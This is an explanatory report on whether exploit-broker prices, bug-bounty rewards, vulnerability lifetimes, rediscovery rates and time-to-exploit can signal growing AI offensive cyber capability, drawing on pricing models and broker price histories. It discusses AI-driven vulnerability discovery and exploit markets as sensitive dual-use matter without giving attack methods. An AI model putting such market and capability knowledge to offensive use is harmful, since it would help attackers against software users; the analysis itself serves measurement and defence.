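# Exploit prices and vulnerability lifetimes as leading indicators of AI offensive cyber capability

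## What are these measures, and what would make one a leading indicator?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner forbids, such as handing over private files or running a stranger's code. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses such a flaw. Governments, criminals, security firms and software makers pay for knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and researchers have long measured how many years individual flaws survive and how soon attackers exploit them.

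Finding a serious flaw in well-tested software used to take a skilled person weeks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) describes how the strongest AI models can now do this across large codebases with little human guidance. If finding flaws now takes that much less work, the exploit market and the lifespans of bugs should change, perhaps early enough to warn of growing offensive capability, meaning the ability to break into systems. The candidate measures are the prices that exploit brokers pay, the rewards that vendors pay, the age of bugs when they come to light, how long they stay secret, how often different people independently find the same one, and the delay before attackers use them.

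### One bug, from writing to repair

In a hypothetical example, a programmer writes an image decoder, which turns compressed pictures into pixels. One line of the code copies as many bytes as the file header specifies without checking that they fit in the memory set aside for them. Anyone who sends a suitable picture can overwrite the memory beyond that space. Nobody notices the bug, and the decoder ships in a popular messaging app.

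| Date | Event | What starts, stops or appears |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2019 | The bug enters the code | Age in code starts |
| 3 February 2025 | Ines, a researcher, finds it and tells nobody | Secret lifetime starts |
| 5 May 2025 | Ines sells an exploit to a broker | Broker price |
| 1 September 2025 | The broker's customer attacks with it, unobserved | Nothing public |
| 12 January 2026 | Tomas, who has never met Ines, finds the bug and reports it to the vendor | Rediscovery; a bounty follows |
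| 10 March 2026 | The vendor releases a patch and the bug becomes public | Age in code and secret lifetime stop; time-to-exploit starts |
| 17 March 2026 | A security firm observes an attack | Time-to-exploit stops |
| Late 2026 | Most users have installed the patch | Nothing |

While Ines keeps quiet, the bug is a zero-day, a vulnerability that its vendor does not know about or has not patched when someone uses it. Definitions vary a little. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines a zero-day by the lack of a public patch. *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) counts an attack as zero-day if it comes before the vulnerability is publicly disclosed. If a flaw has been announced but not patched, it is still a zero-day under the first definition, but a new attack on it is not a zero-day attack under the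 second.

An exploit broker is a company that buys exploits from researchers and resells them, mostly to governments. A broker would probably have little interest in the decoder bug alone, because a modern phone isolates its image decoder from the rest of the system. Ines has to build an exploit chain, which combines several exploits to reach a goal such as full control of the phone. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* that the high figures on brokers' public price lists are offers for exclusive, working capability of this sort. The amount Ines actually receives is normally known only to her and the broker.

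Tomas takes the other route, a bug bounty, which is a reward that a vendor pays for a private report of a vulnerability in its own product. The vendor requires less than a broker does. The report must give it enough evidence to act, but the exploit need not be stealthy or reliable. Mosk explains that the finder then customarily gives the vendor a fixed period, often 90 days, before details become public. In the example the vendor needs 57 days. Meanwhile an authorised organisation, often the vendor itself, reserves a number for the bug in the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) system, and on disclosure it publishes the CVE record, the public catalogue entry for that vulnerability.

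The remaining measures are intervals, and each depends on dates that somebody may or may not be able to see.

Age in code is the time from a bug's introduction to its discovery or its fix. Here it is just over seven years measured to the patch, and a little under six measured to Ines's discovery, which no outsider can date. The date of introduction can also be hard to establish. Open-source projects keep a history of every change, but for closed products Mosk has to use the number of affected releases as a stand-in for age.

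The bug's secret lifetime, the time from private discovery to public disclosure, is 400 days. Only Ines and her customers could have calculated it. The RAND study was unusual because Ablon and Bogart obtained a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits, covering 2002 to 2016. They also found that the categories "alive" and "dead" are too crude. For example, if the vendor had rewritten the decoder in 2025 for an unrelated reason, the bug would have disappeared from new versions without an announcement, but the exploit would still have worked against old ones.

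The rediscovery rate is the share of vulnerabilities known to one party that another finds independently within a stated period. It depends heavily on that period. Tomas finds the vulnerability 343 days after Ines, which counts as a rediscovery within a year but not within 90 days. The rate also depends on the data source. Ablon and Bogart compared a private stockpile with vulnerabilities that later became public. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) uses the Chromium and Firefox bug trackers, where a rediscovery is a repeat report made between the first report and the fix. A tracker would cover only the 57 days between Tomas's report and the fix, and it would have no record of Ines's discovery.

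Time-to-exploit is the number of days from a vulnerability's patch or disclosure to its first observed use in an attack. Once a patch is out, the bug is an n-day, a vulnerability that is already public, and attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to locate the flaw. The bug in the example has a time-to-exploit of seven days. If investigators later uncover the attack of September 2025, that figure becomes minus 190, negative because the attack came first. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) calls this interval "disclosure to exploit" and uses "time to exploit" for a count that starts at the earliest dated sign that anyone knew of the bug.

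Many studies take the attack date from the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* requires each listed vulnerability to have a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. A failed attempt against a decoy machine counts as exploitation, but scanning for vulnerable systems or publishing demonstration code does not. A vulnerability is therefore listed after somebody has seen an attack, sometimes long after, and Bonhomme and Dulaunoy treat the listing date only as an upper bound on the true attack date.

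None of the measures covers the last row of the table. But Bilge and Dumitras note that the threat ends only when users have installed the patch, and Ablon and Bogart think that perhaps most offensive operations rely on already known vulnerabilities.

### Leading, and leading what?

Economists classify statistics by when they change relative to the business cycle. Building permits are a leading indicator because they tend to fall before a recession begins. Payroll employment is a coincident indicator because it falls along with output. The average length of unemployment is a lagging indicator because it keeps rising after recovery has started. These labels depend on the target being tracked, and "offensive cyber capability" could mean at least three different targets.

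AI offensive cyber capability could mean what the best models can do, whoever has access to them; what ordinary attackers can obtain; or what attackers actually do. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of AI in vulnerability research, sort systems into those available only inside the organisation that built them, those open to selected partners, those anyone can sign up for, and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. A criminal gang can count on access to the last two groups, so what ordinary attackers can obtain trails the best models by the time a capability takes to spread. What attackers actually do may differ again. Pesoli and colleagues stress that attackers have substitutes, and a gang with an excellent bug-finding model may still find a stolen password cheaper.

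The same measure can be a leading indicator of one thing and a lagging indicator of another. If decade-old bugs suddenly began to surface in large numbers, the surge would lag the capability of the best models, since some laboratory would already have built the model responsible. It might still lead attacks, provided that defenders got the model before criminals did.

Laboratories and government institutes already test models directly, but prices and lifetimes are still of interest, partly because those tests have limits. The strongest models already score at or near the maximum on many of them. Lbath and colleagues add that most tests use puzzles built for the purpose or bugs that the testers have reproduced or planted, so they do not establish what a system achieves on real software or how much of the work a human still did. The most capable models are also often available only through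 interfaces that their developers control. Finally, testing a model cannot show whether criminals have it or have any use for it.

### The assumed chain of causes

The idea assumes a causal chain in which better models make it cheaper to search for bugs, which brings in new finders and lets existing ones cover more code. The additional searching changes how long bugs stay secret, how often finders independently discover the same bug, and how much an exploit sells for. Some of these effects eventually reach victims.

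The cost per validated finding measures the link from better models to cheaper search. It is all spending on a search divided by the number of confirmed vulnerabilities the search produced. Counting only confirmed vulnerabilities is important. Pesoli and colleagues argue that a system can generate suspected vulnerabilities very cheaply and merely move the expense onto the people who must check them.

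Bounty data measure the next link, where cheaper search leads to more finders, because bounty programmes count both reporters and reports. The age of bugs in code belongs at this link too. If people and machines re-examine code that experts have already searched closely, they should find older bugs, and the average age of newly disclosed bugs should rise. If those older bugs ever run low, the average would fall again.

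Rediscovery and secret lifetime come one step later, because they depend on how many people are searching and how likely each is to find a given bug. If each of *n* independent searchers has a probability *p* of finding a particular bug within a year, the probability that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, ten searchers give about 10% and a hundred give about 63%. As the number of searchers grows, bugs known to one party should be found by others more often and stay secret for less time. Real searchers are not independent, though, and those who run the same model over the same programs will probably find the same bugs more often than the formula implies. Where bugs are very plentiful, *p* is tiny, so rediscovery could stay rare despite a great deal of searching.

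Broker prices respond last among the market measures because they depend on demand and scarcity as well as on the cost of finding a bug. Time-to-exploit falls outside this sequence because nobody needs to search for a bug once its patch is public. A shorter delay would therefore be evidence of faster exploit writing, but little evidence of faster discovery. Negative values are different because those attackers had the bug before the public did. Time-to-exploit is also the measure closest to what attackers do.

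Defenders' use of AI complicates every link between capability and these measures. A vendor can use a strong model to find and fix bugs in its own code that attackers would otherwise have found or bought. AI capability could then grow quickly while exploits became scarcer and more expensive.

### Four tests for an indicator

We should be able to predict which way a leading indicator will move as capability grows. If growing capability could push a measure up or down, any movement could be taken as confirmation. Broker prices have this problem, for the reason just given. Rediscovery is a better measure here because more searching should raise it. A flat rediscovery rate would count against the claim that capability is growing, or at least against the assumption that bugs are scarce enough for different searchers to find the same ones.

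An indicator must also be public and prompt. Secret lifetime does badly on both counts, because the data are private and a bug's lifetime can't be measured until the secret ends. The lifetime of a bug that Ines finds today may not be known until 2033. Recently discovered bugs that are already public necessarily had short secret lifetimes, so averaging the completed cases without correcting for this will show lifetimes shrinking even if nothing has changed. Other intervals fail because nobody releases the dates. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found no public date for when any of them was reported to the vendor.

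These measures can also be distorted, deliberately or not. A broker's price list is an advertisement, and a vendor can double its bounties for budget or publicity reasons. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy point out that catalogues sometimes list large batches of old cases on a single day, so the listing dates don't show when the attacks happened. Under a directive that CISA (2026) issued in June, a listing in the KEV catalogue is also one of the factors that decide how fast US federal agencies must patch. A change in how the agency runs the catalogue could shift the dates even if attackers' behaviour stayed the same.

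The hardest requirement is attributing a change in the measure to AI. The number of disclosed bugs can also rise because more organisations issue CVE records, bounties have gone up, or there is more software. Lbath and colleagues observe that few records include the name of the tool used to find the bug. One workaround is to compare groups with unequal access to a model. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected large US firms access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong bug-finding abilities, under a programme called Project Glasswing, while its terms barred Chinese and Russian companies. Mosk uses the barred firms as a comparison group, assuming that the proportional gap between the two groups' disclosures would have stayed constant without the programme. Because Chinese firms had capable models of their own, the comparison isolates the effect of access to one model over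 the alternatives, which is narrower than the effect of AI.

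## Why should a price reveal the cost of finding a vulnerability?

The argument that prices can measure security is older than AI bug-finding. In *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, Schechter (2002) observed that people buy firewalls because they understand what a firewall adds, but they cannot tell which of two complex programs is harder to break into. Feature lists do not help them, because rivals copy the features and every vendor still advertises its product as the most secure. Schechter proposed comparing products by their cost to break, the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find a vulnerability in a system and exploit it.

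Cryptographers already judged ciphers this way, by estimating what an attacker would spend to break them with the cheapest equipment and the best known method. A cipher that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief. Schechter adds that this holds only if the thief cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. With popular software, attackers usually can spread the cost, because an exploit for one copy of a program tends to work on the others. The cost to break is therefore more useful for ranking products, or for tracking one product over time, than for deciding whether a program is safe enough.

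Nobody can calculate the cost of finding an unknown flaw in ordinary software, so Schechter proposed to measure it with a market.

### How a reward puts bounds on the cost

Suppose a software company offers $100 for a working exploit against a rival's product, and someone sells it one. A criminal could have bought it for the same price, so the cost to break the rival's product is at most $100. For its own product, the company offers a standing reward of $250 for each new vulnerability, repairs every reported flaw, and waits until the reports stop. Anyone who expected to find another flaw for less than $250 had a reason to try, so the cost to break the company's product should now be at least $250. The company can then advertise, without the rival's cooperation, that its product is harder to break. The figures come from *Bug Auctions* (Ozment, 2004), which criticises and extends the scheme.

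A high fixed reward wastes money on easy bugs, so Schechter suggests starting low and raising the reward until somebody claims it. Suppose Ines could find a bug for $5,000 and Tomas could find it for $8,000. Ines would like to wait for a higher reward, but once it passes $8,000 Tomas has a reason to search too, so she should sell somewhere between the two figures. Competition between finders keeps the price near the cost of the search, and the second-cheapest finder's cost sets the upper limit.

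Prices formed this way would show what many searchers can do, but anyone using them to track AI could miss a large advance that only one searcher has. If one laboratory builds a model that finds the bug for $50 and keeps the model private, the next-cheapest finder is still Ines at $5,000, so the laboratory could sell at close to the old price. If a model that strong goes on general sale, many searchers have costs near $50 and the reward stays low.

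Ozment treats the scheme as an auction in which a single buyer raises its offer until one of many sellers accepts. In one of his examples, a company restarts the reward at $100 after each report and launches the product once fourteen days have passed without a report and the reward has reached $436. After the launch, it restarts the reward at $250 and pays for four vulnerabilities. It then receives no reports for thirty-two days and issues press releases saying that a $1,018 reward is unclaimed.

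An unclaimed reward is imperfect evidence of how much it costs to find a vulnerability. Ozment concedes that it only approximates the cost to break, because the reward also has to cover the seller's risk and transaction costs. Searchers must also cover the cost of searches that find nothing and the time it takes to learn the product. A vulnerability worth more than $1,018 on the black market may never reach the company. *Decentralized Attack Search and the Design of Bug Bounty Schemes*, a later theoretical analysis, shows that only people whose search costs fall below some threshold take part, and that even an unlimited crowd may miss a bug unless some of its members can search at no cost. A larger pool of potential searchers can even lower the chance of a find, presumably because each of them expects a smaller chance of being first.

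A claimed reward is hard to interpret as well. The claimant may be an ordinary user who stumbled on the flaw and spent nothing. A dishonest finder can report a bug to the vendor and then sell it to criminals, who can use it until the patch arrives, so the reward is only part of what that finder earned. Testers can also agree to hold back their reports until the reward reaches a minimum they set.

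Ines is under pressure to sell early only if Tomas is likely to find the same bug. Ozment assumes that some vulnerabilities are easier to find than others, so different searchers tend to reach the same ones first. If vulnerabilities are scattered at random, a finder risks little by waiting, and a rising reward no longer serves its purpose. How closely price follows cost therefore depends on the rediscovery rate, which AI may be changing.

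The scheme is also expensive. A vendor that advertises a cost to break of $20,000 must pay that amount for every new vulnerability anyone reports. Reports often surge just after launch, when customers start using the product in ways the testers did not foresee.

The cost of finding a flaw is only one factor in the danger to users. *Quantitative Approaches to Software Security & Information Privacy* (Greenstadt, Malan and colleagues, 2005) calls the expected cost of finding a vulnerability "security strength" and treats the risk of running the software as a separate quantity, which depends partly on the number of potential adversaries. A cheap AI model could lower security strength and raise that risk, but a price would at best reflect the change in security strength.

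### Which kind of market would give the most informative price?

Rainer Böhme, who studies the economics of information security, compared several designs for vulnerability markets in 2005 and 2006. The abstract of *Vulnerability markets*, his talk at the 22C3 hackers' congress in Berlin, describes the existing market as "neither structured nor liquid". A researcher with a vulnerability to sell had no going rate to look up and no ready supply of buyers. *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006), a post on the Financial Cryptography blog, quotes from his survey of bug challenges, bug auctions, brokers, exploit derivatives and cyber-insurance.

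A bug challenge is a public reward like Schechter's, and its closest modern equivalent is the bug bounty. The price is easy to see, but the vendor sets it, so it mostly reflects the vendor's own decision unless the vendor adjusts it until reports start or stop.

Unlike brokers who now sell to governments, those in Böhme's survey, such as iDefense and TippingPoint, bought reports from researchers and circulated them to paying subscribers, including vendors and firms that wanted protection before a patch existed. A year's subscription cost more than ten times the reward for one report, and the broker's profit depended on how many subscribers it signed up. Neither the subscription price nor the reward measures the researcher's costs.

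The same post reports a black-market price. According to Alexander Gostev of the security company Kaspersky, two or three competing Russian groups charged $4,000 in December 2005 for an exploit for a flaw in the way Windows displays Metafile images. Somebody had found the flaw around the start of that month, and working code took a few more days. The groups sold to anyone with the money, so $4,000 was the price of one copy of an exploit that other criminals already had, rather than the market price of a serious Windows vulnerability. The number of copies is unknown, and an exclusive buyer would have paid a different price for the same flaw.

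Exploit derivatives avoid this problem because nobody has to hand over a vulnerability. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) reproduces a short account of Böhme's proposal, in which an exchange issues contracts in pairs. One contract pays out if nobody finds a vulnerability in a named program by a set date, and the other pays out if somebody does. Suppose the winning contract pays $100. The pair is then worth about $100, and if the second contract trades at $30, traders collectively put the chance of a find at about 30%. If the release of a new AI model pushed that price to $60, the change would be public before anyone disclosed a bug. Vendors, their investors and insurers could buy the contracts to offset possible losses, so trade would not have to rely on speculators.

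Böhme found both derivatives and insurance acceptable. He rated derivatives higher as a timely indicator, and insurance lower because its transaction costs are presumably high. He described the comparison as qualitative and a starting point for discussion. Insurance premiums have another weakness as a measure of software flaws, because a policy may also cover stolen passwords, fraud and the cost of restoring systems.

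Others doubted that such markets would work. Adam Shostack, on his blog Shostack + Friends (2008), imagined two bank employees trading on whether their banks would suffer a breach. Both look at their bank's password rules, but one concludes that security is excellent and the other that it is terrible, so their trades add little information. That objection is stronger for breaches at private companies than for flaws in a program that any trader can examine. Holz (2008), in *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, objected that when most computers run the same software, one flaw can trigger many claims at once, and whoever sold the protection may be unable to pay.

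The event is also hard to choose. Somebody will almost certainly find a vulnerability this year in a web browser that receives security fixes every month, so a contract on that event would trade near $100 regardless of AI's capabilities. The contract would need to name something rarer, such as a complete takeover with no action by the user. Even then, the price would be a probability, and converting it into a search cost would require knowing how many people were looking.

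Derivatives would still be the best leading indicator among these designs, and Schechter's rising reward would come closest to measuring cost. But the prices outsiders can follow come mainly from bounty programmes and brokers' published offers, which are less closely tied to cost.

### What else goes into the price

Pesoli and colleagues set out what separates price from cost in a short formula. For an outcome *o*, which may be anything from an unconfirmed report to a finding packaged with its fix, they write:

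*P*ₒ = *f*(*U*ₒ, *S*ₒ, *X*ₒ, *R*ₒ, *A*ₒ)

*U* is the outcome's usefulness to the buyer and *S* is its scarcity. *X* covers exclusivity and operational constraints, *R* covers legal and disclosure risk, and *A* covers the available substitutes. The function *f* has no stated form, so the formula cannot produce a dollar figure. It is more useful as a list of what must stay constant before anyone can read a change in price as a change in cost. The formula omits the cost of production. Pesoli and colleagues say that this cost limits supply but does not determine the price alone, so it acts mainly through scarcity.

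They therefore refuse to infer private exploit prices from the published costs of AI searches. The two figures also often describe different goods. In one experiment, Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit Firefox bugs and obtained two crude exploits, at about $2,000 each, which worked only in a test environment with security features removed. Brokers' offers in the millions are for complete exploit chains, so $2,000 is not an estimate of what such a chain costs to make, let alone of its price.

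Earlier automation gives reason for caution. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many altered inputs until it crashes, made some kinds of bug much cheaper to find, as did tools that trace a program's possible paths mathematically. But high-end vulnerability research stayed expensive. A crash is often useless to an attacker, and an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail against a well-defended target.

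In April 2026 the Internet Governance Project, a policy research group at Georgia Tech, argued that bounties would fall, in an article that includes the AI prompts used to draft it. The group says bounties were high because few people could find critical bugs, and that if AI cuts the cost of a discovery from thousands of dollars to tens, a supply shock will erode those prices. Falling prices are plausible for simple bugs, but "tens of dollars" is too low. The figure comes from the run that found the campaign's best-known bug. That run cost under $50, but nobody could have picked it out in advance. The whole campaign took a thousand runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, at an average of several hundred dollars each. The group also expects the bounty market to split, with automated services finding routine bugs and people earning bounties for flaws that models still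 miss. Pesoli and colleagues predict a split too, in which unconfirmed reports lose value and production-grade exploit chains remain a separate, expensive good. On either account, we could infer little about the price of a phone exploit from a fall in the price of ordinary bugs.

### The most a buyer would pay

The price of an exploit must lie between the least a seller would accept and the most a buyer would pay, and AI can move both limits. The models below use hypothetical figures to show the direction of these changes, not to estimate actual prices.

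The buyer's limit depends on how long the exploit will last. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a vulnerability has no intrinsic price. Its value is the expected payoff from lasting access for a particular buyer, minus the costs of discovery, upkeep, exposure and the passage of time. In a simple version, access is worth *v* dollars a year for as long as it lasts. The buyer discounts future benefits at a yearly rate *r*, and the access is lost, through a patch for example, at a yearly rate *h*. A benefit that lies *t* years ahead is then worth *v* multiplied by e^(−(*r* + *h*)*t*) today, and adding up all future benefits gives:

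Value = *v* / (*r* + *h*)

The loss rate *h* has the same effect as a higher discount rate, because a future dollar of benefit is worth less if the exploit may stop working before then. The average life of an exploit is 1/*h* years, and when *h* is small it is close to the chance of losing access within a year. In the table, *v* is $1 million and *r* is 0.10. The first row uses the loss rate implied by the average secret lifetime in the stockpile Ablon and Bogart studied.

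| Yearly loss rate *h* | Average life | Most the buyer would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.145 | 6.9 years | $4.1 million |
| 0.29 | 3.4 years | $2.6 million |
| 0.5 | 2 years | $1.7 million |
| 1 | 1 year | $0.9 million |

The buyer's limit falls by more than three quarters from the first row to the last, although the cost of finding the exploit stays the same. If vendors used AI to find and fix old bugs quickly, exploit prices could therefore fall sharply even if finding vulnerabilities became no cheaper for exploit sellers.

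Maintenance costs lower the limit further. Ellis points out that an exploit needs repeated maintenance as the target changes, and that on hardened targets this is the largest cost over the exploit's life. If maintenance costs $300,000 a year, the buyer in the first row would pay at most $2.9 million instead of $4.1 million. An AI that did the maintenance for almost nothing would bring the limit back to nearly $4.1 million, so in this case better AI would raise the price.

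The yearly value of access could also increase, perhaps because a government with better AI can analyse more of what it steals. At a loss rate of 1, access would have to be worth about $4.5 million a year to bring the buyer's limit back to $4.1 million.

### The least a seller would accept

A seller has to recover the cost of failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, one success takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so the break-even price is *c*/*p*. At $200,000 an attempt and a 10% chance of success, that price is $2 million.

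| Situation | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Break-even price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $200,000 | 0.10 | $2 million |
| AI halves the cost | $100,000 | 0.10 | $1 million |
| AI halves the cost, defenders' fixes halve the chance | $100,000 | 0.05 | $2 million |
| AI halves the cost, defenders' fixes cut the chance to a quarter | $100,000 | 0.025 | $4 million |

The break-even price falls only if the cost per attempt falls by a larger proportion than the chance of success. In the last row, searching costs half as much as before, but an exploit costs twice as much to produce. The third row is equally misleading for anyone watching prices, because attackers and defenders have both improved a great deal and the price has not changed.

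Small sellers need more than the break-even price because they may run out of money before they find a vulnerability. A team with $2 million can afford ten attempts in the first row and has a 35% chance of finding nothing. In the last row, the same money pays for twenty attempts, but the chance of finding nothing rises to 60%. Teams that cannot bear that risk would leave the market, and the rest would face less competition.

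These limits tie price to cost only loosely. In the original case, the seller needs $2 million and the buyer would pay up to $4.1 million. The price could double within that range just because one side got better at bargaining. Competition among many sellers would push it toward $2 million, where it would reveal their costs, while a single seller could hold it near the buyer's limit. If defenders' fixes raised the seller's requirement to $4 million and the yearly loss rate to 1, the buyer would offer only $0.9 million and there would be no sale. A broker could still advertise a price, but it would no longer correspond to any transaction.

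### Telling the cases apart

Better AI can therefore raise exploit prices, lower them or leave them unchanged. To learn anything from a price movement, an observer needs a second measure that moves differently under each explanation.

| Explanation | Price | What else should change |
|---|---|---|
| Search becomes cheaper while targets stay the same | Falls | Cost per successful exploit falls; more sellers and more sales |
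| Exploits stop working sooner | Falls | Secret lifetimes shorten; search costs need not change |
| Attackers find cheaper ways in | Falls | Fewer sales; more break-ins use stolen passwords or known bugs |
| Defenders' fixes outpace the savings from AI | Rises | Cost per attempt falls but success rates fall faster; fewer sales |
| Access becomes more valuable to buyers | Rises | More buyers and more sales; lifetimes and success rates hold steady |

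The number of sales would be especially helpful. When sales are growing, a falling price suggests cheaper supply and a rising price suggests stronger demand. Shorter lifetimes complicate this rule, because a buyer who wants continuous access has to replace dead exploits more often and may buy more of them even as each one loses value. An observer would therefore also need data on lifetimes or rediscovery rates.

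The exploits being priced must also be comparable from year to year. A broker's offer for a phone exploit cannot be compared directly with an earlier one if the broker now requires the exploit to work without any action by the phone's owner, or no longer requires exclusivity. If a price series ignores such changes, a rise in price may reflect stricter requirements even though the cost of meeting any given set of requirements has not changed.

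Pesoli and colleagues ask organisations that publish the results of AI bug-finding campaigns to report the number of runs, the cost of the failed ones, the engineering work behind the system and the time to the first useful finding. They also ask for the number of exploitable findings, since a campaign can find many genuine bugs but none that an attacker could use. Outsiders could use these figures to estimate *c* and *p* for defenders' searches. Exploit sellers' own figures, including the number of exploits they sell, would remain private.

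## What have exploit brokers' prices done?

Outsiders lack sales figures, so they have to follow exploit prices mostly through advertisements. RunSafe, a security company, once launched an index of exploit prices, and CyberScoop quoted its chief executive calling the price and volume of transactions "a leading indicator" for anyone thinking about the next attack. But brokers' public lists give no volumes, and nobody is obliged to trade at the listed prices.

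### The public lists

Zerodium, a US-based broker, published the first full price list in November 2015. According to SecurityWeek, it was apparently trying to attract bug bounty hunters. The top offer was $500,000 for an exploit against iOS, the iPhone's operating system. A few weeks earlier, Zerodium had run a promotion offering up to $1 million for the same kind of exploit. The halved payout that Fortune (2016) reported was the end of that promotion.

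Much of the later history comes from Ellis's price compilation, *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI research agents assembled from court records, leaks, journalism and archived price lists. It ranks evidence in eight tiers and puts brokers' lists in the sixth, marked "offer only". The table shows the most each broker publicly offered for full control of a phone or for a browser exploit. Crowdfense is based in Dubai, and Operation Zero is a Russian broker that sells to Russian buyers.

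| Date | Broker | iPhone | Android | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 | $100,000 | $80,000 |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million | $3 million | $1.5 million (Chrome on Windows) |
| September 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million | $2.5 million | $500,000 (Chrome) |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million | $20 million | Phones only |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million | $3 million (Chrome) |
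| April 2026 | Crowdfense | $7 million | $5 million | $3 million (Chrome on phones), $1.5 million (Chrome on desktops) |

The last row comes from TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege*, whose researchers consulted Crowdfense's site on 4 April 2026, the month of Claude Mythos Preview's limited release. ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, written that month or later, gives the same top prices for iPhone and Android. None of the later accounts mentions a broker changing its list, and Crowdfense's phone offers have not changed since 2024, with one possible exception. In 2024, SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reported an offer of up to $9 million for an exploit chain delivered by text message. TrendAI's copy of the list does not include that offer, and its highest price is $7 million. Crowdfense may have withdrawn the offer, or TrendAI may have left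 it out.

By then, few price lists were left to compare. Zerodium appears to have closed in early 2025, when SecurityWeek found its price list gone and its social media posts deleted. The US government sanctioned Operation Zero in February 2026. According to the compilation, Operation Zero's founder had already cut the $20 million offer to $2.5 million in August 2025. But the headline of the article it links to is about a new start-up offering $20 million for tools to hack any smartphone, so the cut needs better evidence.

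### How fast did the offers rise?

In a 2022 paper on exploit brokers, Dellago, Simpson and Woods estimated that prices rose about 44% a year. At that rate, prices double roughly every 23 months. According to the compilation, they measured the maximum prices brokers published, so the figure is not an estimate of what anyone paid.

The yearly growth rate between two prices *t* years apart is (later price ÷ earlier price)^(1/*t*) − 1, and it depends heavily on which two prices are compared. Zerodium's top iPhone offer rose from $500,000 in November 2015 to $2 million in September 2019, also 44% a year. But the $2 million was for a zero-click exploit, which needs no action by the phone's owner, and published accounts of the 2015 offer don't mention that condition. The closest match to the 2015 offer may be Zerodium's September 2019 offer of $1 million for a one-click exploit, which requires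 the owner to open a link. Using that price gives growth of 20% a year.

Crowdfense's lists are easier to compare because its phone offers in both 2019 and 2024 were for zero-click chains. Over that period, its iPhone offer grew by about 18% a year and its Android offer by about 11%. If the iPhone offer had grown by 44% a year, it would have passed $18 million by 2024. Crowdfense offered $1.5 million for Chrome on Windows in 2019 and the same amount for a complete desktop Chrome chain in April 2026. The Chrome price seems to have doubled only if one compares the old desktop offer with the newer phone offer.

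Brokers' listed prices have also fallen in response to a glut of exploits. In September 2019 Zerodium cut its one-click iPhone offer from $1.5 million to $1 million and halved its offer for one-click attacks through Apple's iMessage to $500,000. iTnews' *Android exploits now pay more than iOS ones* reports that zero-click iMessage offers rose from $1 million to $1.5 million at the same time. Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, blamed a surplus of iPhone exploits. In *Exploit Sellers Say There Are More iPhone Hacks on the Market*, he told Franceschi-Bicchierai that full Android chains had become very hard and time-consuming to develop. In 2020 a security engineer quoted by SecurityWeek also attributed falling iPhone prices to larger supply, and thought Apple's own high rewards had drawn more researchers to the platform.

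That episode suggests that an AI-driven glut might first lower offers for the easier exploits, while offers for zero-click chains held steady or rose. No published list from 2026 shows this pattern. But the broker that made the 2019 cuts is gone, and a broker short of good exploits has little reason to advertise that it pays less.

### Offers and completed sales

Zerodium's offer for an Android exploit was "up to" $2.5 million, so the advertised price was a maximum. A broker can reject an exploit or pay less if it is unreliable or works only on certain phone models. Mark Dowd, whose company Azimuth Security sold exploits to governments, emphasized the words "up to" on a slide about the offer, as a host of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever recalled.

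The best-known court case is that of Peter Williams, former general manager of Trenchant, a US defence contractor that builds exploits for allied governments. Williams stole eight exploits from the company between 2022 and 2025 and sold them to Operation Zero. He pleaded guilty, and a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. He received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, or about $162,000 per exploit. Operation Zero's $20 million offer is about 124 times that, a gap described in the compilation as "the single most important data point in modern pricing analysis".

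The comparison is limited because the $20 million was for a complete phone chain, and nothing in the published accounts shows that any of the eight exploits was one. Williams was also selling stolen goods, had not paid to develop them and could hardly approach other buyers. The agreed price may have been higher than $1.3 million. One contract alone, signed in December 2023, was for $2 million, so Operation Zero seems to have promised more than it paid. The case shows that this broker bought real exploits for far less than its headline figure, but the same discount can't be assumed for other price lists.

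Older records allow closer comparisons. The compilation draws on an analysis of emails that hackers leaked in 2015 from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company that bought exploits. The first row below comes from a paper by the researcher Charlie Miller about his attempt to sell a flaw.

| Sale | First price | Price paid |
|---|---|---|
| Linux flaw sold to a US agency, by 2007 | $80,000 offered, if it worked on one version of Linux | $50,000 |
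| Adobe Reader exploit, exclusive, 2014–15 | $100,000 asked | $80,500 |
| Windows privilege escalation exploit, exclusive, 2014 | $150,000 asked | $95,000 |

Another agency had offered Miller only $10,000 for the same Linux flaw. In the two Hacking Team sales, the seller received 81% and 63% of the asking price. In its first price list, published soon afterwards, Zerodium offered $80,000 for an Adobe Reader exploit and $50,000 for a privilege escalation exploit, which gives an attacker who is already inside a computer wider control over it. One of these prices was almost the same as in the recent sale, and the other was well below it. Hacking Team bought from intermediaries, so its prices include their margins, but even without those margins, the sales do not fit the compilation's rule that brokers pay 30–70% of what they advertise.

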